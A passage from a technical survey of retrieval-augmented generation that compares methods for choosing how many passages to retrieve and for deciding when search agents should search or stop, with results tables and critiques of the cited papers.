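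*Learning to Truncate Ranked Lists for Information Retrieval* (2021) compared its model, AttnCut, with a fixed cut-off, which uses the same k for every list, and an oracle, which uses the correct relevance labels to pick the best k for each question. The oracle therefore gives an upper limit for any cut-off rule. *List-aware Reranking-Truncation Joint Model for Search and Retrieval-augmented Generation* (2024) extended this work to RAG with a model that jointly reranks and truncates a list.

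These models learn from lists in which every document has a relevance label. Few developers have such labels for their own documents, so rules that need only the similarity scores are attractive.

### A fixed score threshold

The simplest of these rules keeps every passage that scores above a fixed threshold. A threshold of 0.65 would work for questions A, B and C in the earlier example, but real scores for different questions are rarely on the same scale.

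*Principled Context Engineering for RAG* (Chakraborty, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested cosine-similarity thresholds on NeuCLIR, a collection of test questions and documents. A threshold of 0.50 kept an average of 76% of the relevant text snippets, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across questions. Raising the threshold to 0.60 cut the average to 43%. A developer therefore has to set the threshold precisely, and even then it works much better for some questions than for others.

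### Cutting at the largest gap

Adaptive-k, the method of Taguchi and colleagues, uses the differences between scores, which stay the same when all the scores shift together. It works as follows:

1. Score every passage against the question and sort the scores from highest to lowest.
2. Subtract each score from the one above it to get the gaps.
3. Find the largest gap and keep every passage before it.
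4. Add the next five passages as a buffer, in case relevant ones rank just below the gap.

The method searches for the gap only in the top 90% of passages, because the largest drop in similarity sometimes comes among the least similar ones. It needs no training and no extra language model calls. The table shows the method applied to the three questions.

| Question | Relevant passages | Largest gap | Gap rule alone | With the buffer |
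|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.21, after rank 1 | 1 passage | 6 passages |
| B | 8 | 0.14, after rank 8 | 8 passages | 10 passages (the whole list) |
| C | 0 | every gap is 0.01 | 1 passage, if ties go to the first gap | 6 passages |

Without the buffer, the gap rule cuts in the right place for questions A and B. Adding the buffer gives A five distractors, one more than a fixed K of 5 would. Question C has no meaningful gap, but the rule has to cut somewhere, so it returns passages even though none is relevant.

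*Bridging Semantic Gaps in RAG through Generated Context Knowledge Fusion* (2026) uses a stricter gap rule, cutting at the first gap that is far from the mean, measured in standard deviations. The first gap for question A is 2.8 standard deviations above the mean, so it would probably qualify. If no gap stands out, the method cuts where the curve of scores bends most sharply. That doesn't help with question C, whose scores fall in a straight line, and the method cannot return zero passages.

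Taguchi and colleagues compared Adaptive-k with Self-Route on the HoloBench questions that ask for complete lists. Self-Route starts with 5,000 tokens and switches to the full text if the generator classifies them as insufficient. These are the results with GPT-4o.

| | 5,000 relevant tokens | 10,000 | 25,000 | 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, Adaptive-k | 76% | 69% | 66% | 67% |
| Recall, Self-Route | 66% | 45% | 30% | 22% |
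| Answer score, Adaptive-k | 48.6 | 37.1 | 33.5 | 30.1 |
| Answer score, Self-Route | 41.9 | 32.4 | 25.7 | 19.3 |
| Prompt tokens, Adaptive-k | 24,600 | 20,200 | 25,800 | 39,700 |

Adaptive-k's recall stayed near 70% as the relevant material grew tenfold. According to the paper's summary, Adaptive-k beat Self-Route by up to 9 points in answer accuracy, but the detailed results include larger leads, such as 10.8 points for GPT-4o in the last column of the table.

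Average recall was steady, but recall varied widely between questions. Its standard deviation was 30 to 38 points, so the rule kept nearly all the evidence for some questions and missed most of it for others. With 50,000 relevant tokens, a fixed budget with about the same average prompt length (41,300 tokens) reached 77% recall, ten points more than Adaptive-k.

On three sets of questions with short factual answers, Adaptive-k used about 930 tokens per question, over 99% fewer than the full text. GPT-4o answered 73% of the questions correctly with Adaptive-k, compared with 50% with the full text, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 77% with the full text to 63% with Adaptive-k.

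### Grouping the scores into clusters

Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cluster-based Adaptive Retrieval*, describe a method that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase uses to search its developer documentation. It retrieves N candidates, converts their scores to distances between 0 and 1, and groups neighboring distances into clusters. Each place where a new cluster starts is a possible cut-off. If a cluster starts at rank i, its score is

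score(i) = g(i) / g_max + i / N,

where g(i) is the gap just before rank i and g_max is the largest such gap. The method cuts before the cluster with the highest score.

The second term favors longer lists. Suppose there are ten candidates, and clusters start at ranks 2 and 9. If the largest gap comes before rank 2, cutting there scores 1 + 0.2 = 1.2. If the gap before rank 9 is 40% as large, cutting there scores 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3, so the method keeps eight passages instead of one. If all the candidates fall into one cluster, the method keeps all of them, which would be the worst possible result for question C.

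On 300 clearly worded questions, the method reached 98% accuracy with an average of 2.1 passages, compared with 97% for K = 3 and 99% for K = 5. Xu and colleagues also report 60% fewer tokens, 22% less delay and 10% fewer hallucinations, with no loss in answer relevance.

The claim that the method beats every fixed K depends on a combined measure called TES. The published figures match accuracy divided by ln(1 + number of passages), a formula that strongly favors short lists. The method scored 0.866. A fixed K of 1 would score higher if its accuracy were just over 60%, but the comparison includes only K = 3, 5 and 10.

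The paper also reports that use of the search tool rose by 200% after Coinbase adopted the method. This isn't evidence for the cut-off rule, because Coinbase replaced keyword search with a complete RAG system at the same time, and the growth figures start four weeks after the change.

### Finding where the noise begins

*Tail-Aware Adaptive-k* looks for the point below which the scores behave like noise. It first estimates where the curve of ranked scores bends, then tests nearby cut-offs, up to 84 ranks on either side of the bend when there are 1,000 candidates. For each cut-off, it fits a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model of extreme values, to the scores below. Relevant passages left below the cut-off should make the fit worse, so the method chooses the cut-off with the best fit.

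The formula printed for finding the bend can't be the one the researchers used. It places the bend at the largest value of (y − x)/√2, where x is a passage's rank and y its score, both rescaled. Because y falls as x rises, that value is always at rank 1. Yet in one of their tests, cutting at the bend alone recovered 89% of the relevant passages.

The full method recovered 94% to 95% of the relevant passages on three question sets. Its F1, which combines precision and recall, was 2 to 3 points below an oracle's and 14 to 22 points above Adaptive-k's.

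These results are less impressive than they look, because precision was only about 50% and the oracle's was 52% to 54%. If half the candidates were relevant, keeping the whole list would give an F1 of 66.7%, close to the method's score of about 66%. The comparison doesn't include a fixed K or the whole list, so it is unclear how much the statistical test contributes.

The effect on answers was also much smaller. Average accuracy was 61.6%, compared with 60.4% for Self-Route and 57.8% for Adaptive-k. On MuSiQue, both older methods gave slightly better answers.

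### Predicting K from the question

A classifier can choose K before the search, using only the wording of the question. Iratni and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to predict whether a question takes two, three or four steps. The system then retrieves that many passages. The classifier was right 87% of the time across three datasets and about 77% on MuSiQue.

On MuSiQue, the classifier made answers worse with all four retrieval systems tested, because retrieving exactly as many passages as there are steps misses a needed passage whenever an irrelevant one ranks above it. On MultiHop-RAG, it improved exact-match accuracy with all four, by 0.2 to 2.7 points.

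The approach worked better when the system retrieved five passages and a language model then picked the best ones, up to the number set by the classifier. With the strongest retriever, this raised accuracy on MuSiQue from 17.7% to 19.9%. Accuracy was 17.1% when the language model chose the number itself, so the predicted number helped. However, the classifier was trained on labels from datasets that record the number of steps in each question, and ordinary user questions have no such labels.

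*Pre-retrieval Query Clustering for Adaptive Top-k Document Retrieval in RAG Systems* (2026) groups past questions by similarity and estimates a suitable K for each group. A new question gets the K of its group. In a live comparison with users, this method raised F1 by 37%. It used up to 14% fewer tokens for easy groups without losing accuracy, and it identified up to about 17% more medical treatments for difficult groups.

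### Choosing passages as a set

The methods so far set a cutoff in the ranking. A set selector can skip a high-ranked passage and keep a lower one. For the earlier question about where the author of *Lady Susan* was born, a good selector would keep one of the three near-identical passages and the lower-ranked passage that gives the birthplace.

Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Ranking to Selection*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to do this. It receives the question and 30 numbered passages, and outputs the numbers of those it selects. The probability of selecting passages i₁ to i_k is

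P(i₁, …, i_k) = P(i₁) · P(i₂ | i₁) · … · P(i_k | i₁, …, i_{k−1}),

where every term also depends on the question and all the candidates. Each choice can therefore take the earlier ones into account, and the model stops when it has enough.

Meng and colleagues compared this selector with seven rerankers. They tested the rerankers with every K from 1 to 8, and 5 was best for most of them. The table shows the answers' F1 scores.

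| Question set | Best reranker | Set selector | Set selector without multi-step training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 61.1 | 66.3 | 47.0 |
| MuSiQue | 25.0 | 28.9 | 14.7 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 36.4 | 46.1 | 27.0 |
| Legal | 23.9 | 28.7 | 28.5 |
| Computer science | 19.9 | 29.4 | 29.8 |

The selector's training data included questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue. When trained without them, it did worse than every reranker on both sets, so much of its lead there may come from training on similar questions. The law and computer science results are better evidence, since the selector led by 5 to 9 points on those sets without training on them.

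Feng, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Necessity of Adaptive Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use a simpler selector. They tell a language model to list the helpful passages in order of relevance, or to output zero if none would help. This can give the right result for question C. GPT-4 can follow the instruction without special training. As a cheaper alternative, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 100,000 questions labeled by GPT-3.5, then on 5,000 labeled by GPT-4.

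A set selector shortens the generator's prompt but has to process all the candidates itself. It saves money only if it is much cheaper to run than the generator.

### Guaranteeing a level of recall

Conformal prediction replaces a guessed threshold with one based on labeled examples. Chakraborty and colleagues define a snippet's distance from the question as 1 minus their cosine similarity. To keep relevant snippets with probability 1 − α, they take n snippets known to be relevant to other questions, sort their distances from smallest to largest, and use as the threshold the distance at position

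(n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 99 relevant examples and α = 0.10, the cutoff is the 90th smallest distance among those examples. The system keeps any new snippet whose distance is at or below this cutoff.

The guarantee assumes that the new data are exchangeable with the examples, meaning that shuffling them together would not change any probabilities. A new relevant snippet is then equally likely to take any of the 100 positions among the 99 examples, so it has a 90% chance of falling within the first 90. The assumption can fail if users start asking different kinds of questions or the developer adds a different type of document.

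The method met its recall targets on two collections. On NeuCLIR, filtering with a 95% target removed 22% of the retrieved text and raised the F1 of the generated answers from 0.69 to 0.72. An 80% target removed 53% of the text and left F1 at 0.68, about the same as without filtering. A fixed K of 30 removed 30% of the text but kept only 76% of the relevant snippets.

The guarantee holds only on average across questions. When the distance comes from cosine similarity, the method still applies one threshold to every question, so a question with unusually low scores can lose all its evidence even when the average meets the target. The guarantee also covers only snippets that the retriever found, and it depends on relevance labels that a language model generated.

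A threshold that keeps most of the relevant passages can also keep a larger number of irrelevant ones. *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (2026) claims that a similar method guarantees both that most relevant passages are kept and that most kept passages are relevant, but only the first guarantee follows from the mathematics. Suppose the threshold keeps 9 of 10 relevant passages and 50 of 1,000 irrelevant ones. Recall is 90%, but precision is only 15%.

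### Do these methods beat the best fixed K?

Setting the number of passages for each question with Adaptive-k usually doesn't beat a fixed budget. In Taguchi and colleagues' full results, for each of five generators, a single fixed budget did at least as well as Adaptive-k on both types of question. They argue, however, that developers cannot easily know the best fixed budget in advance. The scores below are averaged over the four amounts of relevant text for complete lists and over the three question sets for short answers.

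| Generator | Fixed budget (tokens) | Complete lists: fixed | Complete lists: Adaptive-k | Short answers: fixed | Short answers: Adaptive-k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 25,000 | 33.5 | 30.7 | 74.0 | 69.7 |
| GPT-4o | 25,000 | 38.6 | 37.3 | 77.0 | 73.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50,000 | 47.7 | 46.9 | 75.0 | 62.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 5,000 | 31.6 | 31.5 | 76.3 | 74.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50,000 | 45.9 | 42.7 | 77.3 | 76.3 |

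This comparison favors the fixed budgets, because they were chosen after the results were known, and some of the differences are too small to matter. A developer could still find a good budget by testing a sample of questions, though. Adaptive-k's clearest advantage is that it uses fewer tokens. On short-answer questions with GPT-4o, it used about 930, compared with 19,400 for the fixed budget.

Iratni and colleagues tested their classifier with an ideal retriever that ranks every gold passage first. On MuSiQue, the classifier gave 53.5% exact answers, 5.4 points more than K = 5 but only 1.2 points more than K = 4, the best fixed value. Most of its apparent gain over K = 5 therefore came from K = 5 being a poor choice. Knowing the exact number of gold passages raised the score to 56.4%.

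### What happens with a different retriever?

Score-based rules can fail badly when the retriever changes. On HotpotQA, Adaptive-k found 71% of the relevant passages with the embedding model BGE, but only 5.5% with another model, GTE. GTE's poor ranking explains most of this drop, since a fixed budget of 1,000 tokens found only 6%. But a fixed budget of 50,000 tokens found 43.5%, while Adaptive-k cut the list off after about 900 tokens. Across the three short-answer sets, GPT-4o scored 64.3% with the passages Adaptive-k selected using GTE, slightly less than the 66.0% it scored with no retrieved text.

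*Tail-Aware Adaptive-k* was much more stable. Its F1 stayed between 65.5% and 66.6% across three families of embedding models and several embedding sizes. But a rule that keeps most of the retrieved passages would also give stable results, since their order would hardly matter.

Combining the classifier with the language model also improved MuSiQue accuracy with all four retrievers, by 0.3 points with keyword search and by 1.2 to 2.4 points with the other three. Meng and colleagues used only one retriever for their set selector.

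### Do stronger generators still benefit?

Feng and colleagues conclude that selection protects weaker generators from noise, but mainly saves money for stronger ones. They tested seven models, one of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, on ambiguous questions, questions with many answers, and "why" or "how" questions. The fixed-K baselines used up to ten passages, with or without reranking. The table gives the average score across the three question sets. The last column uses the best K from 0 to 10 for each question, chosen using the correct answers.

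| Generator | Best fixed K | GPT-4 as selector | Trained 7B selector | Best K for each question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 20.9 (K = 3) | 20.8 | 20.2 | 33.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 26.1 (K = 5) | 26.6 | 26.7 | 42.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1 (K = 10) | 31.0 | 29.8 | 44.2 |
| GPT-4o | 35.3 (K = 10) | 36.1 | 35.6 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.0 (K = 10) | 29.3 | 29.7 | 43.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.0 (K = 10) | 30.2 | 29.4 | 41.6 |
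| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 32.7 (K = 10) | 32.1 | 32.1 | 43.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 34.4 (K = 10) | 33.4 | 32.8 | 45.2 |

GPT-4's selection protected Alpaca, the weakest model. Alpaca's score fell to 17.8 with ten reranked passages and returned to 20.8 with the passages GPT-4 selected. But three reranked passages did just as well, so Alpaca needed a smaller K, not necessarily a different K for each question.

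Most of the stronger models did best with all ten passages. Selecting passages lowered Qwen3's score by 1.0 to 1.7 points when it reasoned before answering, and by less when it did not. Feng and colleagues suggest that reasoning lets a model discard irrelevant passages itself, so missing evidence becomes the greater danger. GPT-4o was an exception, gaining 0.8 points when GPT-4 selected the passages. No test used more than ten passages, so the best fixed K for the stronger models may be higher than ten.

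Choosing the best K for each question would raise scores by another 11 to 16 points, which suggests that current selectors could improve a lot. They could not close the whole gap, though, because a model with up to eleven attempts per question will sometimes give a better answer by chance, and no selector could predict which K will produce it.

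## Can the model decide when to search and when to stop?

A language model can decide when to search and when to stop. On questions that combine several facts, models that search repeatedly are usually more accurate than models given the results of a single search, but they use several times as many tokens. They are also poor at deciding when to stop. Some answer before they have the evidence, and others keep querying a source after judging its results useless. Most still receive a fixed number of results from every search.

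A system has to decide whether to search, whether the results are good enough, and whether to search again. Most methods from 2023 and 2024 added a special component or special training for these decisions. Current search agents make all three in one loop, by writing either another query or an answer at each step.

### Is a search needed at all?

Adaptive-RAG (Jeong et al., 2024) uses a small language model to sort questions into three levels of difficulty. The generator answers the easiest questions from parametric knowledge, the next level with one search, and the hardest with several.

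Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Decide Then Retrieve*, object that difficulty depends on the generator. One model may know a date that another doesn't, so a classifier trained for one system can misdirect another. They propose searching only when

P(retrieval succeeds) × P(right answer from good passages) > P(right answer from memory).

If a search succeeds 70% of the time and the model then answers correctly 80% of the time, retrieval gives a 56% chance of a right answer, assuming a failed search always leads to a wrong one. On these numbers, a model with a 60% chance of knowing the answer should skip the search. The assumption is too pessimistic, though, since Joren and colleagues found that models often answer correctly even when the context is insufficient.

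The system can't observe these probabilities, so it estimates the model's confidence instead. The generator drafts an answer without searching, and the system computes

u = −(1/T) · log P(answer | question),

where T is the number of tokens in the draft. If u is above a threshold, the system searches. A threshold of 0.001 lets the model skip the search only if its tokens had an average probability of at least 99.9% (a geometric average), and a threshold of 0.01 lowers that to 99%.

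*Decide Then Retrieve* also changes the search. The model writes a passage that might answer the question, and the system searches once with the question and once with the model's passage. It takes five results from each search and keeps the three that best match both the question and the model's passage. The table separates the effects of the two ideas, using the 0.001 threshold. Scores are the percentage of exact answers, averaged over five question sets.

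| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Never search | 22.8 | 31.9 |
| Always search, K = 3 | 35.8 | 38.8 |
| Skip the search when confident | 36.0 | 39.6 |
| Always search, with the improved search | 37.8 | 39.8 |
| Both changes | 37.9 | 40.3 |

For the smaller model, almost all of the gain comes from the better search. Skipping searches helps the larger model more, because it can answer more questions without them. The main benefit of skipping is that it reduces the number of searches. At the 0.01 threshold, the larger model skipped 29.5% of searches and still scored 40.3. Drafting an answer first partly offsets this benefit, because it delays every question that does need a search.

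Asking a model directly whether it needs to search worked badly. Qwen2.5-7B requested a search on 0.1% of the questions, although searching raised its score by 13 points.

### Predicting the benefit of retrieval

Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026), in *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, tested which signals reveal that a search will help. They defined the gain from retrieval as

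gain = log(answer quality with retrieval / answer quality without it)

and measured how well each predictor's output correlated with the actual gain. A correlation of 1 would be perfect, and 0 would be useless.

| What the predictor uses | Correlation with the actual gain |
|---|---|
| Statistics about the question's words | About 0 to 0.1 |
| Similarity scores of the results | About 0.1 to 0.2 |
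| Question and passages, read by a trained model | 0.12 to 0.50 |
| The generator's internal state before it answers | 0.35 to 0.61 |
| Question, passages and both finished answers | 0.45 to 0.89 |

The best predictor needs the answers with and without retrieval, so it can't be used to skip retrieval. The one that uses the model's internal state takes less computation but requires access to that state. The weak results in the first row suggest that the wording of a question reveals little about what a particular model knows. They do not refute Adaptive-RAG, because word statistics are much cruder than its trained classifier.

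Better predictions improved the answers modestly. Dado and colleagues used the internal-state predictor to choose between answering with and without retrieval. Falcon-3-10B generated the answers, keyword search retrieved the passages and GPT-4o judged the results. Average quality rose from 0.477 to 0.501 on Natural Questions and from 0.764 to 0.782 on TriviaQA. A perfect chooser would have reached 0.558 and 0.821. On HotpotQA the gain was at most 0.005. Choosing generally helped less with a stronger retriever because there were fewer bad searches to avoid.

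A router can also choose how much retrieval and reasoning to use for each question. *One Size Does Not Fit All!* (Anand, Santra and colleagues, 2026) combined four retrievers with three levels of reasoning and looked for the least demanding combination that answered each HotpotQA question. About a quarter of the questions needed nothing beyond the two least demanding retrievers and the two least demanding levels of reasoning. More demanding combinations sometimes failed where simpler ones succeeded. For example, only the plain embedding retriever found the evidence for a question about the nationality of the actress who played Belle Gold, while the more demanding pipelines with rerankers failed.

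### Are the results good enough?

Self-RAG (2023) trains the generator to grade its own evidence by writing markers, called reflection tokens, in its text. The tokens record whether it needs to search, whether a passage is relevant, whether the passage supports the sentence just written, and how useful the answer is. The system can then compare continuations based on different passages and keep the one with the best grades.

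Corrective RAG, from 2024, adds a small evaluator that scores each retrieved passage, without changing the generator. If at least one score is high, the system splits the passages and keeps only the relevant pieces. If every score is low, it discards the passages and searches the web. Otherwise, it uses both the passages and web results. Unlike a larger K, web search can supply facts missing from the knowledge base, but it can also introduce errors from the web.

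Self-Route, also from 2024, switches to the full text only when the generator itself classifies the passages as insufficient. The full text must fit in the context window.

All three methods depend on a model recognizing when its evidence is incomplete, and Taguchi and colleagues' results for Self-Route suggest that this is hard. With 50,000 relevant tokens, retrieving a fixed 5,000 tokens found 8% of the evidence. Self-Route, which starts from the same budget, averaged 22%. If the full text counts as 100% recall, Self-Route must have switched to it for only about 15% of the questions, since 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.15 ≈ 0.22. With 5,000 relevant tokens, the same calculation gives about 29%. These rough estimates suggest that the generator requested the full text less often when more evidence was missing.

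Grading can also be too strict. *AdaGATE* (Guo, Wang and Wang, 2026) tested a version of Self-RAG that used GPT-4o mini without the original training. It sometimes rejected every passage, which left the generator with no evidence. Its recall was 50%, compared with 66.5% for ordinary retrieval with K = 3, but its answers were slightly more accurate (60.5% compared with 58.5%).

### Searching for what is missing

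AdaGATE, the method that Guo and colleagues propose, repeats the search until it has the facts it needs. Take the earlier question about where the author of *Lady Susan* was born. A first search finds that Jane Austen wrote the novel, and the system then works as follows:

1. A language model lists the facts found so far and the facts still missing. Here it would record the author and note that Austen's birthplace is missing.
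2. The system writes a short query for each gap, such as "Jane Austen birthplace". It also searches with queries based on the original question, in case it has described the gap badly.
3. It scores every candidate passage and replaces weak passages with better ones.
4. It repeats these steps until no gap remains, no useful replacement turns up or it reaches the maximum number of rounds.

The score of a passage c is

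S(c) = λ₁ · gap coverage + λ₂ · corroboration + λ₃ · novelty − λ₄ · redundancy + λ₅ · relevance to the question,

where the λs are weights that Guo and colleagues set by hand. The redundancy term would push out the second and third passages saying that Austen wrote *Lady Susan*. To decide how many passages to keep, AdaGATE cuts at the largest drop in these scores and allows two extra passages, much like Adaptive-k, within a budget of 3,000 tokens.

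The table shows results in percent for 200 HotpotQA questions. In separate tests, Guo and colleagues added either near-duplicates of the gold passages or noise made of garbled and unrelated passages.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Correct answers | Correct with near-duplicates | Correct with noise | Tokens in the passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed K = 3 | 55.9 | 66.5 | 58.5 | 47.5 | 59.5 | 364 |
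| Adaptive-k | 27.8 | 82.0 | 69.0 | 72.5 | 64.5 | 1,116 |
| AdaGATE, up to three rounds | 54.9 | 74.5 | 64.5 | 59.5 | 57.5 | 370 |

AdaGATE found more of the evidence than a fixed K of 3 with about the same amount of text. Guo and colleagues emphasize that it had the best balance of precision and recall, but Adaptive-k gave more correct answers in all three tests by passing more passages to the model. With 200 questions, differences of a few points could be due to chance. The token counts also appear to leave out the model calls that list facts and gaps, so AdaGATE uses more computation than the table shows.

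Two examples show the effect of the stopping rule. Asked about a science fantasy series with companion books about enslaved worlds, the system ran a follow-up search and found the passage that confirmed *Animorphs*. Asked which Mexican Formula One driver besides Sergio Pérez had reached the podium, it found the right answer, Pedro Rodríguez, but no passage that explicitly confirmed his podium finish. It kept searching until it reached its limit, then replied "I don't know."

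### Training a model to search

AdaGATE follows a procedure that its designers wrote. Search-R1 (2025) instead uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many sequences of actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The model reasons in text and can write a query between two markers. The software runs the search and inserts the results between another pair of markers, and the model continues until it answers. According to *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable* (2026), the reward depends mainly on the outcome of the whole sequence.

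Rewarding the outcome avoids the need to label individual searches, but gives little guidance about which search helped. A model that finds the answer and then runs two unnecessary searches can earn the same reward as one that stops as soon as it finds the answer. To address this, later methods such as HiPRAG reward individual decisions to search or not, while Search Wisely takes the model's confidence into account.

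These agents do not search much. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) reports experiments in which versions of Search-R1 averaged about 1.7 to 2.1 searches per question.

Many systems now skip the special training and give a general reasoning model a search tool. This approach has largely replaced separate evaluators and reflection tokens, since the model can assess search results in its ordinary reasoning. Some of the older ideas are still used within the search loop, such as a fallback source or a check for missing facts.

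### Do agents beat a single search?

In *AgenticRAG*, Suresh, Mak and colleagues (2026) report the largest gains, from an agent they built at Microsoft to search company documents. The agent has 15 rounds to answer. In one call, it can send up to five queries and get up to ten results for each. It can also search inside a document, open up to 1,800 lines of it, and summarize its findings when the conversation gets too long.

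Suresh and colleagues measured recall on the BRIGHT benchmark with K = 1. A single search with Microsoft's own search engine scored 8.4%. The agent scored 43.5% with GPT-5-mini and 49.6% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, using fewer than five tool calls on average. Suresh and colleagues describe the higher score as a 5.9-fold improvement, but Microsoft's search engine trades accuracy for speed. The best embedding model scored 27.8% in a single search, and the agent's best score is 1.8 times that.

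On FinanceBench, a set of 150 questions about long company filings, the agent answered 92% correctly with GPT-5-mini, compared with 24% for conventional RAG. The same model scored 94% when given the right pages. Some of this gain probably comes from reading long stretches of a document instead of short passages, not from searching repeatedly.

The Microsoft agent used 52,300 tokens per question on BRIGHT, 2.6 times as many as a single search, and 114,800 on FinanceBench, 7.8 times as many. Searches also add delay, because each new query depends on the previous results. Live web search took about 60 seconds per training example in *MM-DeepResearch* (2026), compared with about one second for a local index. Letting the Microsoft agent send several queries at once reduced its tool calls on BRIGHT from 6.8 to 4.8 per question.

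*Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (2026) compared an agent with a fixed pipeline that included routing and reranking, and concluded that a well-optimized pipeline can match or exceed the agent. The agent was better at rewriting queries, but the reranker was better at picking out the most useful documents. The agent also cost up to 3.6 times as much. Suresh and colleagues themselves send simple questions to ordinary RAG.

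*Quantifying the Accuracy and Cost Impact of Design Decisions* (McCleary and Ghawaly, 2026) measured the value of each additional search by limiting six models to one, two, three or unlimited searches, with five passages per search. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on HotpotQA.

| Model | 1 search | 2 searches | 3 searches | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 70.2 | 86.1 | 86.7 | 92.9 |
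| DeepSeek V3 | 61.0 | 72.0 | 80.5 | 77.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 66.4 | 74.3 | 78.2 | 80.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 41.4 | 66.4 | 72.2 | 68.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 48.2 | 68.3 | 69.4 | 64.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.7 | 61.0 | 63.4 | 65.3 |

The second search raised every model's score by at least 7.9 points, which makes sense for questions that link two facts. On TriviaQA, where one fact is usually enough, GPT-4.1 mini scored between 84% and 86% at every limit.

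This experiment does not show how much of the gain comes from new queries rather than from more passages. Three searches return up to 15 passages while one returns five, but McCleary and Ghawaly did not test a single search with K = 15. They also did not include a conventional single-pass system.

### Stopping on partial evidence

A model can stop searching too early because it treats partial evidence as enough. *DoGBench* (2026) cites SeekBench, a benchmark on which agents trained by reinforcement learning answered before they had sufficient evidence in 76.5% of cases. It also cites CaRT, a study that found models may stop after a certain number of turns instead of checking for the decisive fact.

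This behavior resembles Self-Route's failure on long lists. A passage that names one qualifying college looks like an answer to a question about colleges in California, but it doesn't show how many others qualify.

Agents can also stop before reading what they found. A search tool often returns short snippets, and the agent has to open a document to see the rest. *Before Reasoning Can Fail* (2026) describes agents that retrieve the right document and then answer from the snippet, or read only one of the documents they need. It proposes a software rule that blocks an answer until the agent has opened a document after searching. The agent could still answer without reading everything it needs.

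Stronger models may instead decline to answer too often. When *MC-Search* (2026) gave models a single retrieved item and told them to answer only if confident, Gemini 2.5 Pro often judged the evidence insufficient and declined.

### Searching on when there is nothing to find

When the knowledge base lacks the answer, an agent should notice that its searches are failing and abstain. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found that agents often judge the results useless but, instead of acting on that judgment, query the same source again.

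Changing the instructions did not reliably fix this. When the prompt stated a search budget and counted it down, models with 7 to 8 billion parameters did stop, but when the source kept failing, 51% to 79% of their answers came on the last permitted action. One model quit too readily when it was explicitly allowed to stop. In tests where the source would have recovered after three failures, it answered 55% of the questions before seeing any real result.

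Offering the models an alternative worked better. The researchers added a second search tool, slower and more expensive, with an intact copy of the knowledge base. When the main search always failed, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B switched to the backup after the first useless result. This supports the design of Corrective RAG, which takes a specific next step when it judges the results to be bad. That design doesn't help when no source has the answer.

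*Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning* (2026) lets its agent stop when it concludes either that the evidence is sufficient or that further searching is unlikely to make the question answerable. But the same model makes both decisions, so a model that misjudges evidence can get either one wrong.

Agents also keep searching after they have retrieved every document they need. In tests described in *KARL* (2026), most searches happened after that point. Some of these may have been useful checks, since an agent has no list of gold passages to compare its results against. Reinforcement learning made the agents search more efficiently.

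### Distractors from earlier rounds

An unnecessary search can add distractors to the prompt. *S2G-RAG*, by Li, Zou and colleagues, describes two opposite risks of repeated search: answering from an incomplete chain of evidence, and collecting redundant or misleading text that interferes with later searches. After each round, their system checks whether the stored evidence is sufficient and, if not, what is missing.

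A distractor does more damage in a search loop than in a single prompt because it can shape the next query. If an agent trying to find where the author of *Lady Susan* was born picks the wrong person from a misleading passage, its next search will find that person's birthplace, and the new passage will seem to confirm the mistake.

The evidence that extra searches do harm is less clear. In McCleary and Ghawaly's test, three models scored 2.5 to 4.9 points lower with unlimited searches than with three. Distractors could explain the drop, but so could chance or the shared limit on output tokens. The Minecraft experiment by Thakur and colleagues gives stronger evidence, since extra searches made correct abstention less common.

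An agent can remove old text from its context, as Microsoft's agent does when it summarizes. The summarizing tool made little difference on BRIGHT, where the agent rarely needed it, so the benchmark didn't test how useful the tool is in longer searches.

### Does K still matter inside the loop?

Almost every search call described here has its own K. The comparison in *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable* uses three passages per search and at most four searches, McCleary and Ghawaly use five passages, and Microsoft's agent gets up to ten results per query. The total is at most

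passages retrieved = K per search × number of searches,

minus any repeats. The agent controls the second factor, so a question that needs more evidence can get more.

One could argue that this makes K unimportant, because an agent that misses a passage can search again with better words. This helps when the evidence doesn't resemble the question. For example, a single search needed K = 920 to find the evidence for Banerjee and colleagues' question about who cannot eat a fish dish. An agent could instead work out that vegans don't eat fish and search for "vegan".

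Several studies have varied K inside the loop, and the results depend on the task:

- In *ParallelSearch* (2025), raising K from 1 to 10 increased exact-match accuracy by about 6 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 7 on HotpotQA. Most of the gain came between K = 1 and K = 3.
- *MM-DeepResearch* trained an agent that searches text and images with three values of K. It scored 55.9% with K = 3, 56.3% with K = 5 and 54.8% with K = 10, differences small enough to be chance.
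- *Search More, Think Less* (2026) tested BrowseComp, a set of questions about facts that are hard to find on the web. Raising the number of results per search from 4 to 8 increased one agent's accuracy from 43.8% to 47.0%, and accuracy kept rising more slowly up to 20.
- In *Tessera* (2026), an agent that averaged two to three searches gained nothing from a fourth passage per search, which added about a third more tokens. Replacing the last item in each result with one that preserved more of the web page's structure raised accuracy on one test from 59.2% to 64.4%.

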